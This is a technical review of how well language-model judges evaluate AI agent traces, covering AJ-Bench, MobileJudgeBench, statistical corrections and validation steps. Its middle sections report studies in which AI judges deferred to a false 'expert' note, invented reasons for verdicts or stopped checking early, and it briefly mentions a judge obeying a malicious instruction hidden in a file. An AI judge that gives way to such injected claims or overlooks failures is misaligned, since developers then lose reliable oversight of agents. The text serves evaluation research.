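*AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, tests the first premise more broadly. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled traces in three domains:

- **Search:** the judge checks individual items in a research answer against the web.
- **Data systems:** the judge inspects the files or the Postgres database that an agent has changed.
- **Graphical interfaces:** the judge examines a PowerPoint, Word or Excel document after an agent has edited it.

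For the last two domains, the judge gets a live copy of the final state, made by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment. The search tasks are closer to fact-checking single answers than to judging traces.

The main score is F1, which combines success recall with precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 across the seven types of task from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. These large gains for the same model support the first premise.

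However, F1 ignores failed runs that the judge correctly rejects, so it can hide leniency. Judging by the published error rates, about 47 of the 100 database runs succeeded, and a judge that passed all 100 would have an F1 of about 64. The table shows the two recalls separately for DeepSeek-V3.2, first without tools and then with them.

| Task | F1 | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
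| Broad web search | 64 → 72 | 70% → 83% | 56% → 59% |
| Deep web search | 63 → 82 | 51% → 83% | 79% → 64% |
| Files | 60 → 73 | 70% → 91% | 50% → 51% |
| Postgres database | 66 → 73 | 89% → 94% | 30% → 43% |
| PowerPoint | 58 → 83 | 46% → 79% | 89% → 89% |
| Word | 70 → 79 | 75% → 83% | 61% → 72% |
| Excel | 70 → 80 | 72% → 79% | 67% → 81% |

Tools don't reliably make judges less lenient. They mainly helped DeepSeek recognise good work. Its success recall rose on every type of task, while its failure recall barely changed for files and PowerPoint and fell by 15 points for deep search. Even with access to the database, it passed 57% of the failed database runs. On the same runs, GPT-5 mini's failure recall rose from 54% to 65%, but its success recall fell from 74% to 71%.

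The gain also depends on how much the trace already contains. GPT-5 mini gained between 18 and 31 points on office documents but only 1.8 on databases. A record of clicks gives little idea of what the finished slide looks like, whereas a database trace often includes the agent's own queries and their results. The office sets are small, with 24 traces for Word, so the exact gains on them are uncertain.

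A better model can sometimes make up for a lack of tools. In *AJ-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. The paper concludes that judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them, but only DeepSeek did. *AJ-Bench* did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so the results don't show how much the strongest judge would have gained from them.

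Tools occasionally made a judge worse. The researchers tested four more models on three types of task each. With tools, 11 of the 12 scores rose, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The software around the model also matters. When the researchers switched to ReAct, a framework that makes the model write out its reasoning before every action, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on broad search with tools, compared with 60.8 without them.

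Raising DeepSeek's step limit improved its scores, mostly when the limit had been very low. More reasoning helped less. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 at low reasoning effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with extended reasoning than without it.

### Five agentic judges on fixed pairs of answers

In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three models trained to reason about answers without running checks. In all three benchmarks, the judge has to pick the better of two single answers. The table gives overall scores in percent.

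| Judge | Its own checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Adds correctness checks to a preference score | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several verifiers examine one aspect each | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Chooses a tool to suit the type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
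| Themis | Calls outside tools such as a calculator | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM | None | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | None | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | None | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

The agentic judges had no general advantage. On RM-Bench, only TIR-Judge beat the models without checks, and on JudgeBench, two of those models scored slightly higher than every agentic judge.

These benchmark results are weak evidence about whether tools help judges assess traces, because most of the questions don't need outside evidence. A judge can assess two chat replies by reading them and can often solve a mathematics problem by reasoning. Running code should help most with programming questions. TIR-Judge led the best non-agentic model by 12 points on RM-Bench's code pairs, but it also led by 11 points on chat pairs, where running code helps little. On JudgeBench's code pairs, it was slightly behind.

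The judges differ in their underlying models and training as well as their tools, and some scores come from the original papers while others come from reruns by You et al. They also define an agentic judge broadly, counting Multi-Agent Verification because it divides up the checking, even though its verifiers need not consult anything beyond the answer. AJ-Bench compares the same model with and without tools, so it is better evidence for the first premise. You et al. conclude that the field needs benchmarks made for judges that seek evidence.

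### Errors made with the evidence in hand

*AJ-Bench* also provides evidence against the second premise. It sorts DeepSeek's wrong verdicts by cause. DeepSeek sometimes failed to call a necessary tool and occasionally called the wrong one. But in 78% to 100% of its errors, depending on the type of task, it had used its tools and then either misread what they returned or reasoned badly from accurate evidence.

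In one case, an agent had to find every file with duplicate content and move it to a new folder. The judge confirmed that there were seven pairs of duplicates and that the agent had left one file from each pair behind. It considered the strict reading of the task, under which both copies had to move, but passed the run because it found the agent's looser reading defensible.

An ambiguous instruction may have contributed to that error. In another case, the judge had to assess a repair to a computer-vision program. It read the whole file, including the faulty line, but focused on an irrelevant change the agent had made elsewhere. *AJ-Bench* attributes this to a lack of specialist knowledge. In both cases the judge had obtained the text with its tools, and one more query would not have corrected either error.

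### A false note from a reviewer

In regular use, a judge often receives extra information along with the task and the trace, such as a human reviewer's remark or the result of an earlier automatic check. *Grounded but Not Immune*, a November 2026 study, tested what happens when this extra information is wrong. Earlier studies had found that claims of authority sway judges without tools, but the judges in this study could use tools to check the claim.

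The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. (Opus 4.7 appears as Opus 4.6 in places in the study's introduction, but as 4.7 in its methods, result tables and settings.) Each judged about 980 runs from AJ-Bench's database, file and deep-search tasks, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks).

Each judge first assessed a run three times, and its verdict was the majority result. It then assessed the run three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the trace and reached the opposite conclusion. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column pools all the runs, so it gives most weight to SWE-bench Verified, the largest set.

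| Judge | Database | Files | Deep search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |

The study's headline figure, that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, matches Opus 4.7's average across the five datasets. Some results on individual datasets were higher. For example, Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%) on database runs.

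A judge's accuracy without the false note did not predict how well it resisted the note. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate without it, at 76.3%, but its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges, if a false note accompanied every run it would otherwise have judged correctly. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%. The study suggests that Sonnet may have resisted the note on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench because it had produced those traces. But Sonnet also changed its verdict less often than Opus on the other three datasets, so self-preference isn't needed to explain the difference.

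Chance explains some of the flips. A majority of three verdicts is steadier than a single verdict, but it can still change when a judge repeats the exercise, and the study has no second round without a note for comparison. Chance matters most for the lowest rates, such as Sonnet's 3% on SWE-bench. It is unlikely to account for a rate near 40%, or for transcripts in which the judge cites the expert as its reason for changing its verdict.

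A more basic objection is that an expert's opinion usually deserves some weight, and the judge couldn't know that this one was false. Some deference would be reasonable when the judge has little other evidence, but it is harder to defend after the judge has counted the rows itself. Even a much weaker remark, whose writer admitted to only skimming the trace, led the judge to reverse 8% of correct verdicts across all runs.

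The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which kinds of error they contained. It marked 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked when a note asserted that every listed error was present, but only about 22% when the note just asked it to verify them. Attributing the claim to a domain expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to an earlier language-model judge. The test had no ground truth for the newly marked errors, so some of them may have been real.

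### Three ways of giving in

The researchers sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing what the judge did with and without the note.

In over-trust, the judge does the same work, reaches the right conclusion and then defers anyway. In the database migration, for example, the judge with the note in its prompt again found 200 rows with the right numbers and fields. It ran a few more queries to reconcile this with the expert's view and found no fault. It still wrote that it would defer to the expert, and marked the run as failed with a confidence of 0.70.

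In hallucination, the judge invents a reason for its verdict. One agent had to sort nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then speculated that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real check would be run somewhere else, even though its own tools had shown that the folder was correct.

In under-investigation, the judge stops checking too soon. One task was to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but the agent built its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note saying the work was complete, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and scored the work 95.

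Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. The two open-weight judges had a more even mix. Three language models assigned these labels by vote, and the labels were imperfect. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips and found 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models had labelled about three times as many hallucinations, but both groups found over-trust the most common by far.

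More checks could help a judge that stops early, because stopping has made it passive. They may not help a judge that defers, because it already has the evidence and further queries may only confirm what it is about to disregard.

### Direction and effort

Notes claiming failure were more effective than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Correct passes turned into failures | Correct failures turned into passes |
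|---|---|---|
| Database | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Deep search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

This finding is compatible with leniency, though it looks like the reverse. A lenient judge catches mainly obvious failures, which are hard for a note to explain away. The runs it correctly passes may include more doubtful cases. The study treats the gap as a true bias towards failure because it counts only verdicts that were initially correct. This makes the rates comparable in one respect, but it doesn't make the two groups of runs equally clear-cut.

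The researchers offer two possible reasons for the exception but did not test either. The judges may have seen SWE-bench problems in training, or they may have trouble rejecting a patch and readily excuse one when the agent's own tests passed.

The Claude judges flipped more often on runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The open-weight judges flipped less often on such runs, with correlations of −0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS. The study concludes that telling the Claude judges to look harder won't fix the problem. The correlations can't establish that, because nobody controlled how many turns a judge took. A difficult run may require more checks and also leave a judge less certain, and a note that contradicts the evidence may prompt extra queries, as it did in the migration. Testing the conclusion would require an experiment that sets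 the number of checks in advance.

### Remedies

The researchers tried four safeguards with Sonnet 4.6. They also recorded how often the note corrected a wrong verdict, an effect that a good safeguard should preserve.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
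| Checklist requiring evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second review of verdicts that fail a run | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. A warning written without that knowledge might work less well. The checklist hardly helped. This is consistent with over-trust being the main problem, because a judge that already has the evidence can cite it and still defer.

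The lost corrections matter less than they seem to. Across the four judges, only about a third of the helpful flips came from a new check. In one of those, a web page listing a film director's favourites was inaccessible, and the judge without a note assumed that the agent's claim about it was true. Given a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list. In another 29% of helpful flips, the judge deferred to the note and happened to be right.

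*Grounded but Not Immune* argues against hiding notes altogether because they can prompt useful checks like this one, but its accuracy figures support hiding them. With a contradicting note on every run, and with the corrections counted, Sonnet scored 75.1%, compared with 74.7% without notes. The other three judges scored between 4 and 14 points lower than they did without notes. However, these notes were correct only when the judge had been wrong, which was less than 30% of the time. A competent reviewer would be right more often, so a judge might gain from reading the review.

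### What tools leave unsolved, and what they cost

Tools make judges less passive, but only where the evidence still exists and the judge can reach it. In Ghafouri's simulated hospital, the record system never saved the agents' orders, so a query would find nothing whether an order was correct or wrong. Tools also don't prevent shallowness, since most of DeepSeek's errors came after it had used them. Judges with tools can still be swayed by irrelevant or misleading claims in the prompt, and they can remain lenient even with full access to the result. None of these studies measures whether tools reduce self-preference.

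Using tools makes judging slower and more expensive because the judge calls the model repeatedly and needs an environment to work in. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a thorough judge made 10 to 30 tool calls for one verdict. The researchers had to limit judges to about 40 calls on two datasets after some got stuck in loops, and one hung for 23 minutes while trying to start a display server. For the office tasks in *AJ-Bench*, every trace needed its own cloud machine to replay the agent's actions. The researchers tested only two models with tools across the full benchmark because of the expense. Delays also add up when each check depends on the previous result, as You and colleagues point out, which makes agentic judges awkward for live moderation or for training that needs quick feedback.

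A judge that can run commands might also do harm by altering the database it is meant to inspect or following a malicious instruction hidden in a file. You et al. therefore recommend limiting the judge's tools and actions.

Tools also make verdicts harder to repeat, because the judge may choose different checks on each run and the outside world may change between runs. With tools, the spread of scores over three runs of *AJ-Bench* grew from 0.9 to 1.7 points for GPT-5 mini and from 0.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek. *AJ-Bench* had already excluded search tasks that depended on prices, ratings and other fast-changing facts. Replaying a trace restores a file system or a database to a known state, but a judge that relies on the live web may find that a page has changed or disappeared.

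## Building a trace evaluator and deciding how far to trust it

A trace evaluator usually combines programs that check fixed rules, one or more language-model judges, and people who label a sample of runs. How far a developer can trust it depends on each judge's success recall and failure recall on the developer's own agents, and on how the developer will use the verdicts.

### Matching faults to design choices

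Program checks should come first wherever someone can write the rule down. On the refund desk, a program can compare the sums, confirm that an eligibility check came before the payment, and count the refund calls. Tone, length and authorship don't affect its results.

A very simple check can help. Bodhwani and colleagues recorded whether each simulated customer conversation reached its end, which costs nothing because the trace already shows it. When they compared working agents with deliberately broken ones, this check had a correlation of 0.87 with the verified results, compared with 0.80 for their language-model judging. The broken agents mostly failed by stopping too soon. Detecting agents that finished the conversation but got the task wrong still required the judge, which cost $0.60 per decision and had a correlation of only 0.37 with the verified results in that setting.

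For whatever the programs can't check, each fault calls for a different design choice and a different test of whether that choice worked:

| Fault | Design choice | Test on labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Judge every pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie | Share of pairs with the same winner in both orders |
| Bias from names, votes or reviewers' notes | Remove these fields from the view | Verdicts with and without each field |
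| Self-preference | Hide the agent's name, judge in a new conversation, and consider a judge from another family | Failure recall for each family of agents |
| Leniency | Have the judge describe a correct run before it reads the trace | Both recalls, before and after |
| Passivity | Widen the view, or add a tool that can fetch the missing evidence | Paired discrimination |
| Shallowness | Ask one question per request and require a quotation from the trace | Failure recall, and false alarms on correct runs |

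Some of these choices conflict. Showing a judge more of a run makes it less passive but also gives it more material to overlook. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compared different ways of using roughly the same budget for phone screenshots. A judge built on GPT-5 mini judged 91.2% of runs correctly when it saw 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution, and 86.6% when it saw up to 192 at a sixty-fourth. A developer should therefore change one thing at a time and measure both recalls after each change.

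Another remedy, hiding the agent's closing message so that false claims of success don't sway the judge, has little support. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which three judges assessed software patches with and without the agent's final message. Adding the message did not make the judges pass more failed patches. They could read the patch itself, though, so a false claim may matter more when the judge has little other evidence.

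### From true success rate to measured pass rate

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and succeeds on 600. The judge has a success recall of 90.7% and a failure recall of 45.5%, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard subset of OSReward. It passes 544 of the 600 successful runs. It rejects 182 of the 400 failed runs and passes the other 218. In total it passes 762 runs, so the agent's success rate appears to be about 76% when it is actually 60%.

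Jain and colleagues used the same relation for feedback on student programs, and it holds for any judge and any agent:

measured pass rate = true success rate × success recall + (1 − true success rate) × (1 − failure recall)

A weaker agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time would have a measured pass rate of 0.40 × 90.7% + 0.60 × 54.5%, or about 69%. Both agents look better than they are, and a real gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 7.

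A lenient judge can understate a high success rate. With these recalls, wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out at a true success rate of about 85%, and the judge would understate the success rate of any agent better than that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with recalls of 90% and 70%, whose errors cancel out at 75%.

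Solving the formula for the true success rate gives the correction:

true success rate = (measured pass rate + failure recall − 1) / (success recall + failure recall − 1)

For the first agent, this is (0.762 + 0.455 − 1) / 0.362, or about 60%. Lee and colleagues take the correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect medical screening test.

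The divisor determines how much the correction magnifies errors. Here it is 0.362, so a one-point error in the measured pass rate becomes an error of almost three points in the corrected rate. If the two recalls add up to 100%, the judge passes successful and failed runs equally often, so the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

### Where the correction breaks

The correction requires the judge's recalls for the agent under evaluation. Suppose a developer compares agent A with agent B, which comes from the judge's model family. The judge recognises both agents' successful runs equally well but misses more of B's failures.

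| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 65% |
| Success recall | 95% | 95% |
| Failure recall | 80% | 50% |
| Measured pass rate | 73% | 79% |
| Corrected with the agent's own recalls | 70% | 65% |
| Corrected with agent A's recalls | 70% | 79% |

The judge ranks B, the worse agent, first. Correcting both rates with A's recalls widens B's false lead from about 7 points to 9. No single pair of recalls could restore the right order, because applying the same correction to both agents always leaves the one with the higher measured rate ahead.

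The 30-point gap in failure recall is only an illustration, and measured family effects on traces are smaller. Li reanalysed 1,106 expert-labelled web-agent traces from AgentRewardBench. A judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, while a Llama judge passed Llama's failed runs 7.9 points less often. Only three of 14 such comparisons were statistically significant, so self-preference in these judges was modest at most.

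The agent's ability had a more consistent effect. All 15 evaluators in the AgentRewardBench data passed more failed runs by Claude, the strongest of the four agents, than by Llama, the weakest. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, so Li tested the idea on 35 configurations of a coding agent. The more issues a configuration solved, the more often three judges passed its failed patches, with an average correlation of 0.82. These judges saw only the software issue and the final patch, so they weren't judging traces.

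This is a problem for anyone who measures a judge on the current version of an agent and then uses that judge to decide whether to release the next one. Li examined 20 pairs of successive versions of the coding agent. The judges' raw estimates of the improvement were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the estimate for each new version with the recalls measured on the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points. On the web traces, the same correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

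The increase was larger for coding agents because the judges were poor at rejecting bad patches. GPT-5 mini typically passed 66% of failed patches and rejected 13% of working ones, so the correction divides by about 0.21, which magnifies errors almost fivefold. Some of the added error is magnified sampling noise. Li's ground truth for the patches comes from the software's own tests, which can be wrong. The research code is private, so others can't yet check the analysis.

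A bad correction can also look precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same recalls for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate recalls for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

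Fiedler recommends checking how much the sum of a judge's two recalls differs between the models being compared. For biology, this check clearly showed a problem. For mathematics, the recalls seemed similar enough, but a shared correction still reported a gap of 8.9 points between two models that were practically tied. A shared correction can therefore be misleading when two models are close, even if the check is passed.

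### Confidence intervals and the cost of labels

A corrected success rate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge has assessed a limited number of runs, and people have labelled a limited number of them. Lee and colleagues combine both in one approximate formula for the variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + g² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + f − 1)²

Here p is the measured pass rate, n the number of runs judged, g the corrected success rate, s the success recall and f the failure recall. People labelled m₁ successful runs and m₀ failed ones to measure the recalls. A 95% interval is g plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

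Using the model to judge more runs shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The other two terms shrink only when people label more runs, so additional model verdicts can't make up for a small labelled set.

A developer could also ignore the judge and report the success rate among the labelled runs. Suppose people label 100 random runs from each agent in the table above, and the judge assesses 10,000 runs from each. The human labels alone give a margin of error of about 9 points for each agent. The corrected judge reduces the margin to 7.5 points for agent A but increases it to 15 for agent B, so the developer would get a more precise estimate for B from the labels alone.

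Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge whose two recalls are equal improves on human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%, even with unlimited free verdicts and a true success rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on pairs of chatbot answers met this condition, but one judge, GPT-4.1 mini, met it on an easier set of answers.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers to exam questions. A corrected judge needed fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 of 56 combinations on text questions, and in none on questions with images. A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would help. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct labelling.

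These results come from single answers, but the same calculation applies to traces. Claude Opus 4.8 had recalls of 91.1% and 88.9% on the full OSReward set. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a judge with those recalls would reduce the labels needed by about 44%. On the hard subset, both of its recalls were about 70%, and with those the evaluator would need more than five times as many labels as without a judge.

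Prediction-powered inference, another correction method, avoids the unstable divisor. It takes the success rate among labelled runs and adds the judge's pass rate on all runs minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. If people find 64 successes among 100 labelled runs, and the judge passes 78% of those runs but 79% of all runs, the estimate rises from 64% to 65%. A refinement, PPI++, gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. The labelled runs must come from the agent being evaluated.

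PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it did not remove all the error. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Li found that PPI++ adds little when a developer compares two agents on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, it made the interval 13% narrower on web traces and 5% narrower on coding patches than with human labels alone. Two agents often succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect.

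### A procedure for validating a judge

A developer could validate a judge for the refund desk as follows:

1. Read some traces without the judge and sort the failures into types. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call this kind of manual review the most important activity in evaluation. It also exposes faulty tasks, such as one that never mentions a requirement on which the grader will insist.
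2. Draw traces at random from every agent that the judge will evaluate. Have people label them from the full trace and the final state of the database, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label some of the same traces, so that the developer knows how often the labels themselves are in doubt.
3. Keep labelling until there are enough failed runs from each agent to measure failure recall.
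4. Add clean controls, which are runs that people have confirmed to be correct, along with copies that contain one inserted fault, and calculate paired discrimination.
5. Adjust the judge's prompt and pass mark on one part of the labelled set, then measure it on the rest. Use the same model version, prompt and view as in regular operation.
6. Report both recalls for each agent, with confidence intervals and the number of runs behind each figure.
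7. Repeat the measurement when the agent, judge, prompt or view changes.

Random sampling produces few failures when the agent is good, so a developer may label a larger share of the runs that the judge rejected than of those it passed. This inflates the estimate of failure recall unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 runs and rejects 200, and people label 50 from each group. They find 6 failures among the passed runs and 40 among the rejected ones. Without correction, the estimated failure recall is 40 out of 46, or 87%. But each labelled run represents 16 runs in the passed group and 4 in the rejected group. That gives an estimated 96 failures that the judge passed and 160 that it rejected, so its failure recall is closer to 63%.

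Choi and colleagues use the same weighting but group answers by the evaluated model's confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in their estimated success rate was 4.6 points when they sampled equal numbers from each group and 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Oversampling rejected runs helps find failures, but it can likewise make the estimate of the overall success rate less precise.

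Step 6 includes both recalls because accuracy alone can make a useless judge look good. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 62 customer-service traces, of which about 16% were successful. A rule that marked every trace as a failure was 83.9% accurate, while the best judge was 77.4% accurate. F1 was no better, because a rule that passed nearly every trace scored higher than any of the judges.

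A failure recall based on 30 labelled failures is very uncertain. If the judge catches 24 of agent A's 30 failures, its failure recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%. If A's measured pass rate is 72.5% and the judge's success recall is exactly 95%, that interval implies a true success rate between 61% and 74%. If the judge catches 15 of agent B's 30 failures, the interval for its failure recall runs from 33% to 67% and overlaps with A's. Thirty failures per agent are barely enough to detect even this large a difference in failure recall.

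If the judge catches 96 of 120 failures, the interval narrows to between 72% and 86%. An agent that fails 10% of the time needs about 1,200 runs to produce 120 failures. Even a judge that catches all 30 of 30 failures could have a true failure recall as low as 88%. *MemoReason* (2026), a study of single answers that applies the correction, gives a lower limit of 98.2% for 200 correct verdicts out of 200. However, its 200 labelled examples seem to include both right and wrong answers, so the recall for each type would be based on fewer cases, and its lower limit would be below 98.2%.

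Step 7 requires new labels when the agent changes. Some monitoring tools re-score a fixed set of labelled traces and raise an alarm if the judge's verdicts shift. This can detect an unannounced change to the judge. But, as Li points out, it can't detect when the judge misses a new agent's failures, because the fixed set contains none of that agent's runs.

### Success rates and rankings in MobileJudgeBench

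*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) measured how judges' errors affect the results that developers report. Its benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, combines six judging methods with five language models to make 30 judges, each of which evaluated all 931 labelled phone traces. The researchers then treated each pairing of an agent and a task source as a separate agent, which gave 24 success rates to estimate and rank.

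The table shows five of the judges. The failure recalls are calculated from the published success recalls and balanced accuracies. Rank correlation is 1 when the judge puts the 24 agents in the same order as the human labels.

| Judging method and model | Success recall | Failure recall | Average error in success rate (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench method, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 86.7% | 4.0 | 0.97 |
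| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 84.7% | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.2% | 59.8% | 17.3 | 0.92 |
| A3 method with subgoals, GPT-5 mini | 63.8% | 94.0% | 15.9 | 0.90 |
| AndroidArena method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 92.7% | 14.8 | 0.69 |

The pass-rate formula accounts well for these errors. People labelled 52.8% of the runs successful. With the recalls of the SPA-Bench method on Qwen, the formula predicts a measured pass rate of 71%, 18 points above the human figure. For the A3 method on GPT-5 mini, it predicts 37%, 16 points below the human figure.

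A judge can rank agents fairly well and still misstate their success rates. The SPA-Bench method on Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.92, but its estimated success rates were off by 17.3 points on average. The most accurate judge, the simple baseline on Gemini, judged 90.9% of runs correctly, but another judge came closer to the true success rates because its false positives and false negatives were more evenly balanced. Across the 30 judges, balanced accuracy was the best predictor of how accurately a judge estimated success rates. Precision did not predict the accuracy of either the estimates or the ranking.

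Despite the high correlations, judges' errors moved some agents by as many as 13 places in the ranking. The correlations also make ranking look easier than it usually is, because the agents' true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, and a judge needs little skill to tell those extremes apart. The ranking also compares agents on different sets of tasks, some harder than others, whereas a developer choosing between two agents would run both on the same tasks. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can choose between two good agents whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

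The benchmark results also support revalidating a judge after changing its underlying model. With GPT-5 mini, at least four of the five existing methods misjudged the same 48 runs, 30 of which were successful runs that the judges rejected. With Qwen, there were 78 such runs, and 71 were failed runs that the judges passed. More elaborate methods did not reliably help, since the simple baseline had the highest accuracy with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best method with the other two.

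### Guidance from laboratories and regulators

Published guidance leaves most of these decisions to developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluation guides offer advice to developers, so they are weaker evidence of how either company grades its own agents' traces than an audited account would be.

According to El Filali and Bedar, the law is no more specific. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but gives little indication of what those are. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but does not define a sufficient evaluation. By their account, neither text sets a minimum failure recall for a judge.

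El Filali and Bedar argue that test suites, pass marks and grading logic should be open to audit because organisations use evaluation results to approve or withdraw systems. For a language-model judge, an auditor would also need the exact prompt, the model version, a description of the view, and the labelled runs. Without these, nobody else could reproduce the recalls or tell whether they still apply.

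### What each use demands

Sorting traces for people to read is the least demanding use of a judge, because a person checks every flagged run before anyone acts on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs failed, and the judge has a failure recall of 80% and a success recall of 90%. It flags 40 failed runs and 95 successful ones, so a reviewer finds most of the failures by reading 135 traces. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the other 865 to learn what kinds of failure the judge misses.

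To rank agents, a developer needs evidence that the judge has similar recalls for all of them. If two agents each fail 30% of the time, a 10-point difference in the judge's failure recall creates a 3-point gap between their measured pass rates, even though their true pass rates are equal. In one of Li's comparisons, the solve rate of a coding agent's new configuration was 0.4 percentage points lower than the old one's, but two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. For close decisions like this, Li recommends running both versions on the same tasks and having people label a sample of runs from each.

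The judge and the ground truth must also use the same definition of success. On a set of customer-service traces, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. If the written policy forbids that habit, the judge may have been right. Someone has to decide whether procedure counts towards success before more labels can settle such a disagreement.

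Anyone who publishes a success rate should give the raw pass rate, the corrected rate with its confidence interval, and both recalls measured on that agent's runs. If the human labels alone give a narrower interval, the success rate should be based on those labels. Fiedler adds that anyone reporting an interval should explain which uncertainty it covers, because an interval that accounts only for the number of runs judged omits the uncertainty in the recalls.

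Good average recalls are not enough to trust the judge's verdict on a single run. When the judge passes a run, the chance that the run really succeeded is about 92% for agent A but 78% for agent B. A developer could accept only the judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the other runs to a person, but would need to validate the confidence threshold separately.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested such thresholds on single answers, using 500 labelled examples to set them. Its method reached the target level of agreement with people in 95% of repeated trials on one set of answers, but in only 52% on another. When the researchers instead used GPT-4's stated confidence without adjusting it, its verdicts never reached the target on two of the sets. When a wrong verdict could cost a customer money or put a patient at risk, a person should examine the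 evidence even if the judge is confident.

Using verdicts as a training reward carries a different risk, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common, including any failures that the judge wrongly passes. Failure recall measured before training may therefore overstate the share of failures the judge catches afterwards, so the developer needs to keep checking the agent against ground truth that doesn't come from the judge.
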